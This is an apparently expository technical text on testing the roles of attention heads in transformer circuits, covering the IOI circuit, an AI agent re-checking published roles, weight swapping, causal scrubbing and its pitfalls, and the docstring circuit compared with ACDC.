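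Over 1,000 samples, each of the three Name Movers had a copy score above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Other heads are the right baseline because an ordinary head could easily beat chance. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a random ranking would put a given name in the top five about once in 10,000 tries. For the Negative Name Movers, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the output before ranking the tokens. These heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

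The copy score measures what a head would do if it attended to a name, but not whether it ever does. It also uses the residual stream after the first MLP layer, whereas head 9.9 receives a stream that nine layers have modified. The correlation test avoids both limitations because it uses the head's actual inputs on real prompts.

Both tests would take little compute to run on heads 9.2 and 11.11, which only the automated search found. If head 9.2 attends to the remaining name and has a high copy score, it probably copies names, and its effect may be small just because it copies them weakly. If it attends to names but its copy score is ordinary with either sign, it must be passing on something other than the name's identity, or nothing useful.

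### Sequences of random tokens

The copying test works for heads that write names, but the earlier heads in the IOI circuit have roles that concern repetition and position. To test these roles without the grammar of the IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues drew 100 random tokens and repeated the sequence, so every token in the second half also occurs exactly 100 positions earlier. They then measured each head's average attention to three places.

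| Score | Attention from a token to | Heads that stood out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token | The token just before it | 2.2 and 4.11, the two highest |
| Duplicate token | Its earlier occurrence, 100 positions back | 0.1 and 3.0, among the three highest |
| Induction | The token after its earlier occurrence, 99 positions back | 5.5 and 6.9, among the five highest |

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were also among the 20 heads that contributed most to the correct next token's score. This matters because the usual definition of an induction head requires both the attention pattern and the copying.

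Head 0.10 failed the duplicate-token test. Wang and colleagues found that on ordinary web text it attends mostly to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to the name's earlier occurrence. They call it a "fuzzy" Duplicate Token Head. They also use "fuzzy" for Induction Heads 5.8 and 5.9, whose patterns on IOI prompts are less clear. Head 5.8 attends to the expected token more than to any other except the start token, but with a weight below 0.1.

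Random text is a demanding test of generality because it barely resembles the model's training data. A head that passes will probably behave the same way in many contexts. A failure is harder to interpret. If head 0.10 responds to repeated names but not to repeated tokens in general, we shouldn't expect random tokens to trigger it, and it could still perform its role in the IOI task.

Tests on random tokens confirm that head 5.5 performs induction, but they leave part of its claimed role untested, because in the IOI circuit its output is supposed to mark a position. Wang and colleagues list the checks they left out for lack of time, including whether the Duplicate Token Heads' query and key weights detect matching tokens and whether the same heads' value and output weights copy information about position.

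### Separating position from name

A head's output can contain several kinds of information, and later heads may use only some of them. The S-Inhibition Heads pass on both John's name (the *token signal*) and where it first appears (the *position signal*). Wang and colleagues showed by patching that the position signal matters more. They altered prompts to change one signal or both, and the table gives the logit difference for each combination, including the unaltered one.

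| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name in the sentence | 1.77 | −3.16 |

They summarise the results as 2.31*P* + 0.99*T*, where *P* is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and *T* is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows of the table. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name. All six measured values exceed the formula's predictions by 0.14 to 0.45, so a small constant term would improve the fit. The position signal also seems to be relative, because adding text at the beginning of the prompts used for patching, while keeping the distance between John's two mentions the same, left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 instead of 3.56).

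Wang and colleagues then used the same prompts to find out where the position signal comes from. When they patched in outputs of the Induction and Duplicate Token Heads from prompts with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads. Patching in outputs from prompts with different names in the same positions produced less than 8% of that fall. These earlier heads therefore supply the position signal and almost none of the token signal. The S-Inhibition Heads may get the name from John's second mention, which they attend to directly.

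This is stronger evidence about a role than an attention pattern or a copy score, because it depends on how the rest of the model responds to the information. But the figures describe the Induction and Duplicate Token Heads together. A single head in that group, such as 0.10, could contribute nothing to the 88%, so anyone who disputed that head's role would have to patch it separately.

### An AI agent checks published roles

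Tests like these take skilled researchers a long time, and Haklay and colleagues investigated whether an AI agent could do them. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to describe what each component does. The agent knew from the start that every component belonged to its circuit, so the study does not address whether components belong.

For each component, the agent received 20 task prompts and could request attention patterns, patch activations or apply the *logit lens*, which uses the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to show which tokens an intermediate vector favours. After each round of results, it proposed several hypotheses and designed new experiments, often using its own prompts. It averaged 4.5 rounds per component. Another model, GPT-5, then tried to match each description to a published role. The agent's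 answers were broadly competitive with the published ones but seldom matched them perfectly. A simpler system that received one fixed batch of results and answered in a single pass did about as well.

One disagreement concerned head 2.6 of Pythia-160M. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced an IOI circuit in this model and labelled 2.6 a previous-token head. The agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues then ran the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

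That percentage is too low for an unqualified label but far above chance, since a head in the middle of a long text can attend to many tokens. It also doesn't directly contradict the original label, which came from work on IOI prompts. In that circuit, the head copies information about a name onto the next token, and it could do this reliably while behaving differently on other text. Measuring the same percentage on IOI prompts, at the token after the first mention of the repeated name, would settle whether it does.

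The other disagreement concerned an entity-tracking task, in which a 7-billion-parameter Llama model gets a list of objects in boxes and must predict what one box contains. The published analysis lists 40 "value fetcher" heads, which are supposed to attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples.

| Head | Attends most to the correct object | Logit lens favours a wrong object | Patching the head raises the correct object's probability |
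| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15.5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| 21.3 | 72% | 26% | 3% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |

A true value fetcher should score high in the first column of percentages and low in the other two. (The last column counts only increases of at least one percentage point.) Head 18.3 fits this pattern well. Head 24.5 more often favours a wrong object, and head 14.13 almost never attends most to the right one. Only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the correct object in at least half of the examples. The paper's sample prompt lists seven objects, so picking one at random would be right about 14% of the time, and most of the heads do better than that. Many of them may help retrieve the object, but a single description fits the group poorly.

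### Memory as an alternative explanation

An agent's agreement with a published role is weak evidence if the underlying model has memorized the publication. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed the heads and their roles almost correctly. It named every Name Mover, S-Inhibition Head and Induction Head, and its main mistake was adding two heads to the Duplicate Token class. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced much of the circuit from memory.

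The agent's transcripts showed little sign of this. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, most of its descriptions avoided the published terms, and its answers were imperfect. For the entity-tracking task, Claude did not recognise the circuit but could still guess a plausible algorithm from one example prompt.

To test how much the IOI answers depended on memory, the researchers mixed each experimental result the systems received with a randomly shuffled copy of itself, (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled, for values of α up to 1. A system relying only on memory of the paper would do equally well at every value of α. The accuracy of both systems dropped sharply once α exceeded 0.7, so they must have been using the experimental results.

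Below that level, accuracy hardly changed. Memory may have made up for the missing information, or enough of the signal may have survived. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on one token, an α of 0.6 still leaves at least 0.36 on that token in every prompt, while the shuffled peak lands somewhere different each time, so comparing several prompts could reveal the original pattern. The experiment therefore rules out pure recitation but not some help from memory.

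Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* by leaving out IOI and using 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs. Their agents chose one of five role tags for each component and also wrote a description. The best agent picked the right tag 79% of the time, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common tag. Descriptions were harder to get right. An agent based on one smaller model got 67% of the tags right, but its descriptions scored only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who settles for a tag like "aggregator" or "previous-token head" may therefore still be far from knowing what the component does. The stronger agents usually formed reasonable hypotheses but failed later, when they had to design and run the tests.

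### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test of heads' roles that doesn't need a published answer to compare against. If two heads perform the same function, exchanging their weights should change the model's output very little. For each pair of heads, they swapped the query and key weights, which determine where the heads attend, and separately swapped the value and output weights, which determine what the heads write. After each swap, they measured the change in the model's output distribution, using the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of the KL divergence). The distance between two heads is the average of the two results over 40 prompts.

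They scored each grouping of heads by its average silhouette. A head's silhouette is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is its average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. For example, if *a* is 0.30 and *b* is 0.38, the silhouette is 0.21. The maximum is 1, and a negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

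| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups beat random ones on every task, which supports the idea that their members have something in common. But 0.21 is far from 1, and 0.02 for the coloured-objects task is close to no structure. The best of the agent's fifteen runs beat the published grouping on three tasks, but its average did not beat it on any.

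The useful quantity for a disputed head is its distance to each established class. In the IOI circuit, head 10.0 is closer to the other Name Movers than to heads of other classes. If head 9.2 is too, that would suggest it has a similar function. But swapping two heads that both do nothing on these prompts also leaves the output unchanged, so a short distance is weak evidence of a shared function until a knockout or path patch has shown that the heads matter. Heads in different layers also receive different inputs, so swapping them may change the output even if they have the same function.

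### Roles that hold on some inputs only

The same head often has different published roles in different tasks. Haklay and colleagues' summaries of earlier circuits include several from GPT-2 small.

| Head | Role in the IOI task | Role in another task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9 | Copies the remaining name | Copies the first letter of a word when the model completes an acronym |
| 5.8 | Induction | Carries information about words to the acronym |
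| 5.5, 6.9 | Induction | Pick out the starting year in "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" |
| 2.2, 4.11 | Previous token | Previous token, in the acronym task |

In one run, the agent concluded that head 9.9 specialises in human names. The acronym task suggests that this description is too narrow. The description "copies the token it attends to" would cover both names and letters, so whether the head has one role or two depends partly on how broad the description is.

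Some heads have more than one role, even when described broadly. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head, 12.0, that raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Second" after "First", but also completes acronyms and copies earlier tokens. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimates that over 90% of GPT-2 small's heads perform at least two different tasks. That estimate comes from breaking the attention layers' outputs into simpler features and judging whether the features linked to each head are related. The paper acknowledges that the distinction between one task and several is blurry, and that one head it counted as having several functions could be seen as a general "context" head.

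A component's role can also weaken gradually as the input changes. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports heads in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla that help select the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, but calls the names of these heads "only correct to a first approximation". The signal that marks an option as, for example, the second one was weaker when random letters replaced A to D, and weaker still with numbers.

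A claim about a role should therefore say which inputs it covers, at which token position, and how often the head behaves as described. "Head 2.6 is a previous-token head" omits all of this. Another researcher could more easily check the claim "On text from the Pile, head 2.6 attends most to the previous token in 42% of cases." Claims about Name Movers need the same detail, since nobody had characterised their behaviour outside tasks like IOI when Tigges and colleagues wrote.

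An experimenter can also search for the relevant inputs instead of assuming them. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) replaces a head's output with its average and searches 100,000 training samples for the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsen most. Sorting these tokens by pattern shows what the head does in ordinary text. For a disputed head, the list might contain many sentences like the IOI prompts. If it contained none, that would suggest that the head's effect on the task is a side effect of some other function.

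If a head fits its label on only some inputs, the experimenter should next compare those inputs with the rest. The inputs that fit may share a condition that the label left out, as with head 0.10 and repeated names. If so, the experimenter can test the narrower claim on new prompts. The head may also do something different, but equally consistent, on the other inputs. If neither is true and the head fits the label about as often as an unrelated head would, the label is probably wrong.

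None of these outcomes rules head 14.13 out of the circuit. Its 2% score is evidence only against the claim that it attends to the correct object. If knocking it out reliably harms entity tracking, it still belongs in the circuit, but its role needs a different description.

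## Causal scrubbing: testing a stated role by resampling

Suppose an analyst concludes from a disputed head's attention pattern and output that the head passes on the position of the repeated name. If so, the head's output should be interchangeable between any two prompts where the repeated name is in the same position, whatever else differs. *Causal scrubbing* makes all such exchanges at once and checks whether the model still performs as well. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a series of posts.

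### From a role to a set of swaps

A hypothesis consists of a graph of the model, a simpler graph whose nodes are understandable quantities, and a map that pairs each node of the simpler graph with a part of the model. Every edge in the simpler graph must also exist between the corresponding parts of the model. Under the hypothesis, any part of the model without a counterpart is irrelevant to the behaviour.

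The map determines only which inputs are equivalent for a component, those on which its counterpart has the same value, and not how the activation encodes that value. In one of Redwood Research's examples, a model takes three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines the results, while component C and the third number are irrelevant. A's activation should then be interchangeable between the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both.

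The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a reference input at random and keep its correct answer for computing the loss.
2. For each relevant component that feeds into the output, pick a new input at random from those that agree with the reference on the value of the component's counterpart.
3. Pick one more input with no restriction, and take the activations of all the irrelevant components that feed into the output from it.
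4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for whatever feeds into each relevant component, using that component's new input as the reference, until the search reaches the model's input.
5. Run the model forwards on this mixture, compute the loss, and average over many reference inputs.

Suppose the reference is (5, 6, 7), so the correct answer is yes. For D, the experimenter might draw (1, 9, 2), where the answer is also yes. This becomes the reference for A and B. For A, the experimenter draws an input whose first number is at most 3, such as (2, 7, 5), and for B, one whose second number is greater than 3, such as (0, 4, 8). The model then computes A from a 2 and B from a 4, and everything irrelevant comes from random inputs. None of the original numbers remain, but if the hypothesis is right, the model should still answer yes.

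### Loss recovered

Redwood Research reports the result as the *loss recovered*:

(scrambled loss − scrubbed loss) / (scrambled loss − model's loss).

The scrambled loss is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs, so that the model's outputs have no relation to them. If the model's loss is 0.2, the scrambled loss is 1.2 and the scrubbed loss is 0.4, the hypothesis recovers 0.8 of the 1.0 gap between the scrambled loss and the model's loss, or 80%.

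A score of 80% does not mean that the hypothesis explains four fifths of the model, because the score depends on the baseline. With a scrambled loss of 2.2, the same scrubbed loss would give 90%. The score can also be negative, or above 100% if scrubbing improves the model.

### Two hypotheses about one head

An experimenter can test a disputed head by comparing two small hypotheses, without a theory of the whole model. The first is that the head is irrelevant, in which case replacing its output with its output on any other prompt should preserve the model's behavior. The second is that the head carries a feature *f*, in which case the replacement can come from any prompt with the same value of *f*. For head 9.2 in the IOI task, *f* might be the name that should come next. The experimenter would then replace the head's output on a prompt that should end in "Mary" with its output on another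 such prompt, where the repeated name and the wording can differ.

In this table, a hypothesis passes if the loss stays close to that of the intact model.

| "Irrelevant" (any prompt) | "Carries *f*" (same *f*) | Implication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fails | Passes | The head matters, and *f* covers the information that matters |
| Fails | Fails | The head matters, but *f* is wrong or incomplete |
| Passes | Passes | There is no evidence that the head matters |
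| Passes | Fails | The head may have effects that cancel, or the result may be noise |

When "irrelevant" fails and "carries *f*" passes, the stated role has good support. For example, suppose the model's loss is 0.20, resampling the head from any prompt raises it to 0.50, and resampling among prompts with the same *f* raises it only to 0.23. Then *f* accounts for 0.27 of the head's effect of 0.30, or 90%. The head might still respond to something that usually accompanies *f*, or use only part of *f*. If *f* is a name and its position, a head that carries only the position would pass, so the experimenter should test the two separately.

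If both hypotheses fail, the size of the second failure indicates how much of the effect *f* accounts for. In the same example, a loss of 0.35 would mean that *f* accounts for half the effect, so the description needs an addition, while a loss of 0.50 would mean that *f* accounts for none of it.

If both pass, the result for *f* adds nothing, because "irrelevant" already permits every swap that *f* permits. The head may have no role, but this test knocks out only that head, so another component may have compensated.

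The last combination is possible, though it looks contradictory. Suppose *f* has two equally common values, and a swap raises the loss by 0.1 when the two prompts share *f* but lowers it by 0.1 when they do not. Resampling from any prompt then has no average effect. A head could behave like this if its information about *f* raised the loss and the rest of its output lowered it. The experimenter should repeat the test on more prompts before accepting this explanation.

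The test requires enough prompts that share *f*. Redwood Research notes that if a hypothesis depends on specific names at six positions, only one text on the web may fit. Continuous features raise a similar problem, since two inputs seldom have exactly the same value. Neither problem is serious in the IOI task, because researchers can generate prompts from templates.

### A model that checks brackets

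Redwood Research tried the method on a transformer with three layers of two heads each, trained to decide whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. On random strings its accuracy was 99.99% and its loss was 0.0003. The researchers had already worked out by hand how it seemed to do this. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and if, reading from right to left, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. In their first hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 output the result of the count check, and head 2.1 output the result of the right-to-left check.

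This recovered 88% of the loss. But the outputs of head 2.0 showed an error in the hypothesis. On strings such as ")(()", which have equal counts but start with a closing parenthesis, the head's output favoured "unbalanced". The researchers revised the role of heads 1.0 and 2.0 to "the counts are equal and the string starts with an opening parenthesis", and the score rose to 93%. As they acknowledge, they could not have found the mistake from the 88% score alone, because the two descriptions agree on most strings.

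They then hypothesized more specifically that heads 1.0 and 2.0 get the count from head 0.0, which attends to all later positions and computes the proportion of opening parentheses. This version recovered 88%. When the researchers treated head 0.0 as irrelevant to those two heads and resampled its output from any string, the score fell to 84%. This is a published case of the two-hypothesis test. Head 0.0 carries something that matters along these paths, and the count captures at least part of it, although the difference is only four percentage points.

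A similar account of head 2.1's inputs scored 77%, or 84% after the researchers allowed for head 0.0's small amount of attention to earlier positions. The test of the combined hypothesis mixed as many as 51 strings in one run and recovered 72%.

A model that ignored its input would beat that figure. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so always giving "balanced" a probability of 26% would produce a loss of about 0.57, compared with the scrubbed model's 1.22, and would score 87% on the same scale. One of the researchers later pointed this out and suggested that recalibrating the scrubbed model's overconfident outputs would probably reverse the ranking. Another commenter replied that nobody else should be expected to care about worse-than-constant scores without extensive justification. The scrubbed model did retain some information, since it classified 82% of strings correctly, compared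 with 74% for always choosing "unbalanced".

### Revising an account of induction

A companion post, *Causal Scrubbing Results on Induction Heads*, applies the method to what appears to be the same two-layer model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later used to test induction by path patching. In both studies, heads 1.5 and 1.6 perform induction, and head 0.0 attends to the previous token.

The researchers evaluated the model on web text, but only at tokens after which induction is often useful. Its loss there was 0.160. Resampling the two induction heads' outputs from another text raised the loss to 0.213, which the researchers used as the baseline instead of the scrambled loss. The scores below are therefore fractions of the 0.053 difference and are not directly comparable with the bracket results.

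They tested the induction heads' queries, keys and values separately and then all together.

| Hypothesis about what reaches the induction heads | Query | Key | Value | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard account: the current token for queries and values, the previous token through head 0.0 for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, but the way their attention varies with the text does not matter | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
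| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Heads 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 run normally for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 act for queries as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Head 0.0 also behaves differently near certain tokens, such as quotation marks | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

In every row, the joint score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the standard account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 36%, and the measured score is 35%. Three claims that each look tolerable can therefore make a poor explanation when combined. Some of the researchers who proposed the standard account had guessed roughly the right score beforehand.

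The fourth and fifth rows show that a head's attention pattern can change while its function stays constant. When the current token is "Democratic", head 0.2 attends to every earlier "Democratic" in the text, so its pattern varies with the text. But in this model's first layer, each copy of a word supplies the same value, so the head's output is the same as if it had attended only to the current token. Taking the pattern from another text destroyed this output, which lowered the score in the third row. Letting the heads run normally reversed the drop but left their role unexplained. The hypothesis in the fifth row specifies a role for three of them and loses five points, but the researchers preferred it because it made a stronger claim.

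Like the path-patching results, these scores suggest that the standard account left out first-layer heads that matter, but the scores don't isolate head 0.2's contribution.

### When a false hypothesis passes

Causal scrubbing compares average losses, so opposite errors can cancel. Suppose a model's loss is 0.2 on each of two inputs. Scrubbing changes it to 0.0 on one and 0.4 on the other. The average is still 0.2 and the loss recovered is 100%, although both outputs have changed.

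In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) looked for such failures in small artificial graphs whose workings they knew. They first tested 24 hypotheses about the order of addition in a graph that adds four digits from left to right. The method worked well here. Correct orders had no loss, and the loss generally increased with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong.

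Causal scrubbing failed on a graph that adds up a list of numbers and then mistakenly adds 2. The last number in each list was 1 or −1 with equal probability. The false hypothesis was that this last number is irrelevant.

| Last number | Replacement | Share of cases | Error before scrubbing | Error after scrubbing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |
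| Either | Same as before | 50% | 2 | 2 |

The average error is 2 both before and after scrubbing, and the scrambled error is 6, so the hypothesis recovers 100%. Resampling a disputed head from any prompt could similarly make the head appear irrelevant when it isn't. This kind of cancellation can happen only if the model makes errors that scrubbing can correct, so Scheurer and colleagues advise particular caution with models that do a task badly.

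In another of their examples, the labels are the exclusive-or of two bits (1 if the bits differ), the model returns the first bit, and the false hypothesis is that only the second matters. The average error is 0.5 before and after scrubbing. They count this as 100% recovered, but shuffling the labels also gives 0.5, so the formula with that baseline would be zero divided by zero. This makes the example less convincing than the one with the added 2.

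Vague hypotheses can pass for a different reason. If *f* is the entire prompt, the only permitted swap is between a prompt and itself, so the hypothesis always passes. Scheurer and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which a graph checks whether 1/*x* is less than 1/*y* but the hypothesis describes a single step that checks whether *x* is greater than *y*. The two checks always agree for positive numbers, so the hypothesis passes even though the graph never compares *x* with *y* directly. A reply to their post pointed out that this limitation depends on how detailed the hypothesis is. The method cannot distinguish two sorting algorithms if the hypothesis is only "this part sorts the list", but it can if the hypothesis specifies the intermediate steps.

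One proposal in the replies was to prevent cancellation by taking the absolute change in loss on each input before averaging. In the example with two inputs, this gives 0.2 instead of zero. Scheurer and colleagues also recommend looking at individual inputs, and report that researchers at Redwood Research had begun to do so.

Another proposal was to compare the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the original model's. One objection was that this penalises a hypothesis for failing to reproduce random interference inside the model, which may have nothing to do with why the model performs well. The proponent replied that the apparent noise may come from a mechanism that does little on these inputs but matters on others. The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. Predicting the model's behaviour on new inputs requires accounting for such a mechanism, even if it can be ignored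 when explaining why the average loss is low.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, suggested having an opponent choose the permitted swaps that make the hypothesis look worst. The opponent would search for details that the hypothesis leaves out and that change the score. This would have helped in the bracket study, where splitting the input to head 2.1 into several terms and resampling each from a different string raised the score from 77% to 84%, although permitting more swaps should not make a true hypothesis look better. The researchers concluded that the mixing had diluted misleading signals from individual strings, and did not count the gain as support. An opponent could have insisted on taking all the terms from the same string, which would have returned the score to 77%.

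Redwood Research had already warned in its original post about a related error that matters for the disputed Negative Name Movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10. If a hypothesis treats these heads as irrelevant, scrubbing replaces their outputs with ones from other prompts, so they no longer suppress the right name. The model then does better on this part of the task, which can hide losses caused by other mistakes in the hypothesis. A high score for a circuit without the negative heads is therefore no evidence that they are irrelevant.

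### The cost of separate copies, and the link to ACDC

The algorithm can give the same component a different input on each path to the output, so it needs a tree of separate copies, as the general version of path patching does. Redwood Research confirmed in the comments that the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. Testing a single disputed head avoids this growth because it needs only the original prompt and one replacement.

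Some hypotheses don't need the tree. In the induction study, the simpler graph was the model's own graph with some edges removed, and each remaining component stood for its exact activation. A component could therefore keep its value or, along a removed edge, take its value from the other text. The researchers used the same other text throughout each run, so all copies of a component would have had the same activation, and a program could compute it once.

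ACDC tests this restricted kind of hypothesis, using the corrupted prompt as the other text. Its usual measure, the KL divergence, avoids some of the cancellation in an average loss. But ACDC can only test whether an edge matters. It can't express the claim that head 9.2 carries the remaining name, because that claim permits some replacements along an edge and forbids others.

In a comment on Redwood Research's post, one of ACDC's authors described ACDC and causal scrubbing as steps in the same project. A search like ACDC goes through the model's parts to generate a hypothesis, and causal scrubbing tests it. The author added that causal scrubbing is slow because a graph has many paths, while ACDC is slow because a graph has many edges.

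### Swaps that should change the output

Causal scrubbing makes only the swaps that should leave performance unchanged. In *causal abstraction*, a related approach, researchers also make swaps that should change the output and check that it changes as predicted. Its basic experiment is the *interchange intervention*. They replace one activation in the model with its value on another input, replace the matching quantity in the simpler graph in the same way, and compare the two outputs.

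In the example with three numbers, the answer for (1, 0, 7) is no. If the experimenter replaces A's activation with its value on (8, 0, 4), the simpler graph changes its answer to yes, and so should the model. Causal scrubbing would never make this replacement directly, because the first number is greater than 3 in only one of the two inputs.

An interchange intervention on a disputed head would replace its output with one from a prompt that has a different *f*. Wang and colleagues' test of the S-Inhibition Heads, in which reversing the position signal made the model prefer the wrong name, resembles this. If the model's behaviour changes as predicted, that is strong evidence for the role, since few other roles would produce the same change. But the swap combines a head output for one value of *f* with activations for another in the rest of the model, which may never occur on real inputs.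 A reply on Redwood Research's post urges caution about swaps meant to change behaviour for this reason, since the test might fail even if the hypothesis correctly describes normal operation. Causal scrubbing can have the same problem, as the bracket study's mixture of 51 strings shows.

*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) found that causal scrubbing, causal abstraction and a third method each accept some hypotheses that at least one of the others rejects. A role that passes one of these tests may therefore fail another.

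None of them supplies the role to be tested. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the actual structure. The same risk applies to *f* in the two-hypothesis test.

### Use since 2022

Shlegeris later commented on the original post that few researchers had built on causal scrubbing. He thought this was because it is moderately annoying to implement, makes explanations look bad, and serves a purpose the field had not prioritised. He also wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew what the percentages meant, and that he would rather judge an explanation by whether people can use it, for example to construct inputs that fool the model. Redwood Research abandoned interpretability work a few months after publishing the method, partly because of the poor scores. Another researcher replied to Shlegeris that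 people had used causal scrubbing with some success on very small models, including one that does modular arithmetic, where the published explanation held up well.

The method still appears in recent work. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes it within a general theory that also covers activation patching and path patching. *ScrubID Identifiability Aware Auditing for Mechanistic Interpretability*, an undated paper that cites work from 2025, presents software that supports causal scrubbing but reports results only from activation patching. Neither paper shows that researchers now routinely use the full algorithm on large models. The two-hypothesis test is much easier to adopt, because any software that can patch a head's output can run it once the experimenter has sorted the prompts by *f*.

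## Published cases in which a disagreement was followed up

Conmy and colleagues compared a hand-made circuit with an automated one, head by head, for a small model that completes Python documentation. The disputes over single heads had quite different causes.

### The docstring circuit

Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak published the hand-made circuit in 2023. Their model has four attention layers and no MLP layers. A Python *docstring* explains a function, often with one line for each argument, in the order the function lists them. Suppose a function takes the arguments files, obj, state, size, shape and option, and the docstring has described state and then size. The next line begins with ":param", and the model should continue with "shape". On randomly generated prompts like this, it chose the right argument 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

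Heimersheim and Janiak's circuit has eight heads, and four of them do most of the work:

1. In the function's list of arguments, head 1.4 copies information about "size" onto the comma after it, and head 2.0 copies this information from the comma onto "shape".
2. In the docstring, head 1.4 also copies "size" from the previous line to the newest ":param".
3. At the newest ":param", heads 3.0 and 3.6 use this information to find the argument that came after "size", and copy it to the output.

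The other four heads have supporting roles. Head 0.5 mainly transforms the current token's vector, heads 0.2 and 0.4 help head 1.4 find the right line of the docstring, and head 1.2 makes heads 3.0 and 3.6 less likely to attend to names in the docstring.

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the same prompts. Their corrupted versions had random argument names in both the function and the docstring. They used KL divergence and a threshold of 0.095.

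| Heads | In the hand-made circuit? | In ACDC's circuit? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0, 3.6 | Yes | Yes | No dispute |
| 1.0 | Only as a later addition | Yes | Both analyses support it |
| 1.2 | Yes, in a supporting role | No | ACDC finds it with other settings |
| 0.2, 0.4 | Yes | No | ACDC's corrupted prompts could not test their roles |

The case for head 1.0 is good because two different experiments support it. When Heimersheim and Janiak resampled every head outside their eight-head circuit, the model chose the right argument 42% of the time, and adding head 1.0 to the circuit raised this to 48%. They had no software for editing single edges, so they could not test connections, and ACDC was the first to place head 1.0 in the graph. Neither result shows what the head computes. Also adding heads 0.1 and 2.3 raised the accuracy to 58%, a larger gain than from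 head 1.0, but ACDC's circuit at this threshold contains neither.

The dispute over head 1.2 was about cut-offs. Patching the head lowered the logit difference by 0.20 at one token position and 0.12 at others, and raised it slightly elsewhere. ACDC found the head when Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.005, and also when they used logit difference as the metric with a threshold of 0.067.

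Conmy and colleagues conclude that heads 0.2 and 0.4 are not relevant on the docstring prompts, and that Heimersheim and Janiak had added them by hand. This fairly describes what ACDC measured, but it doesn't show that the model can do without these heads. According to Heimersheim and Janiak, head 0.2 marks the tokens that follow a ":param", and head 0.4 supplies information about which line is the most recent. The corrupted prompts change the argument names but keep every ":param" in place. Both heads therefore supply much the same information in the clean and corrupted runs, so patching them should have little effect.

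Heimersheim and Janiak's evidence for the two heads came from experiments that did change this information. Replacing an earlier ":param" showed that head 0.2 had an effect, although they were less confident about its role. Swapping head 0.4's attention pattern between two arguments in the docstring reversed head 1.4's preference for the later one. The two analyses differ over which information to treat as given in the task, as with the position edge in Miller and colleagues' compiled transformer.

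### Agreement between two poor circuits

Conmy and colleagues also measured how well each version of the docstring circuit reproduces the model. The logit difference here is the score of the right argument minus the highest score of any wrong one.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Hand-made, eight heads with all their connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
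| Hand-made, only the edges described | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
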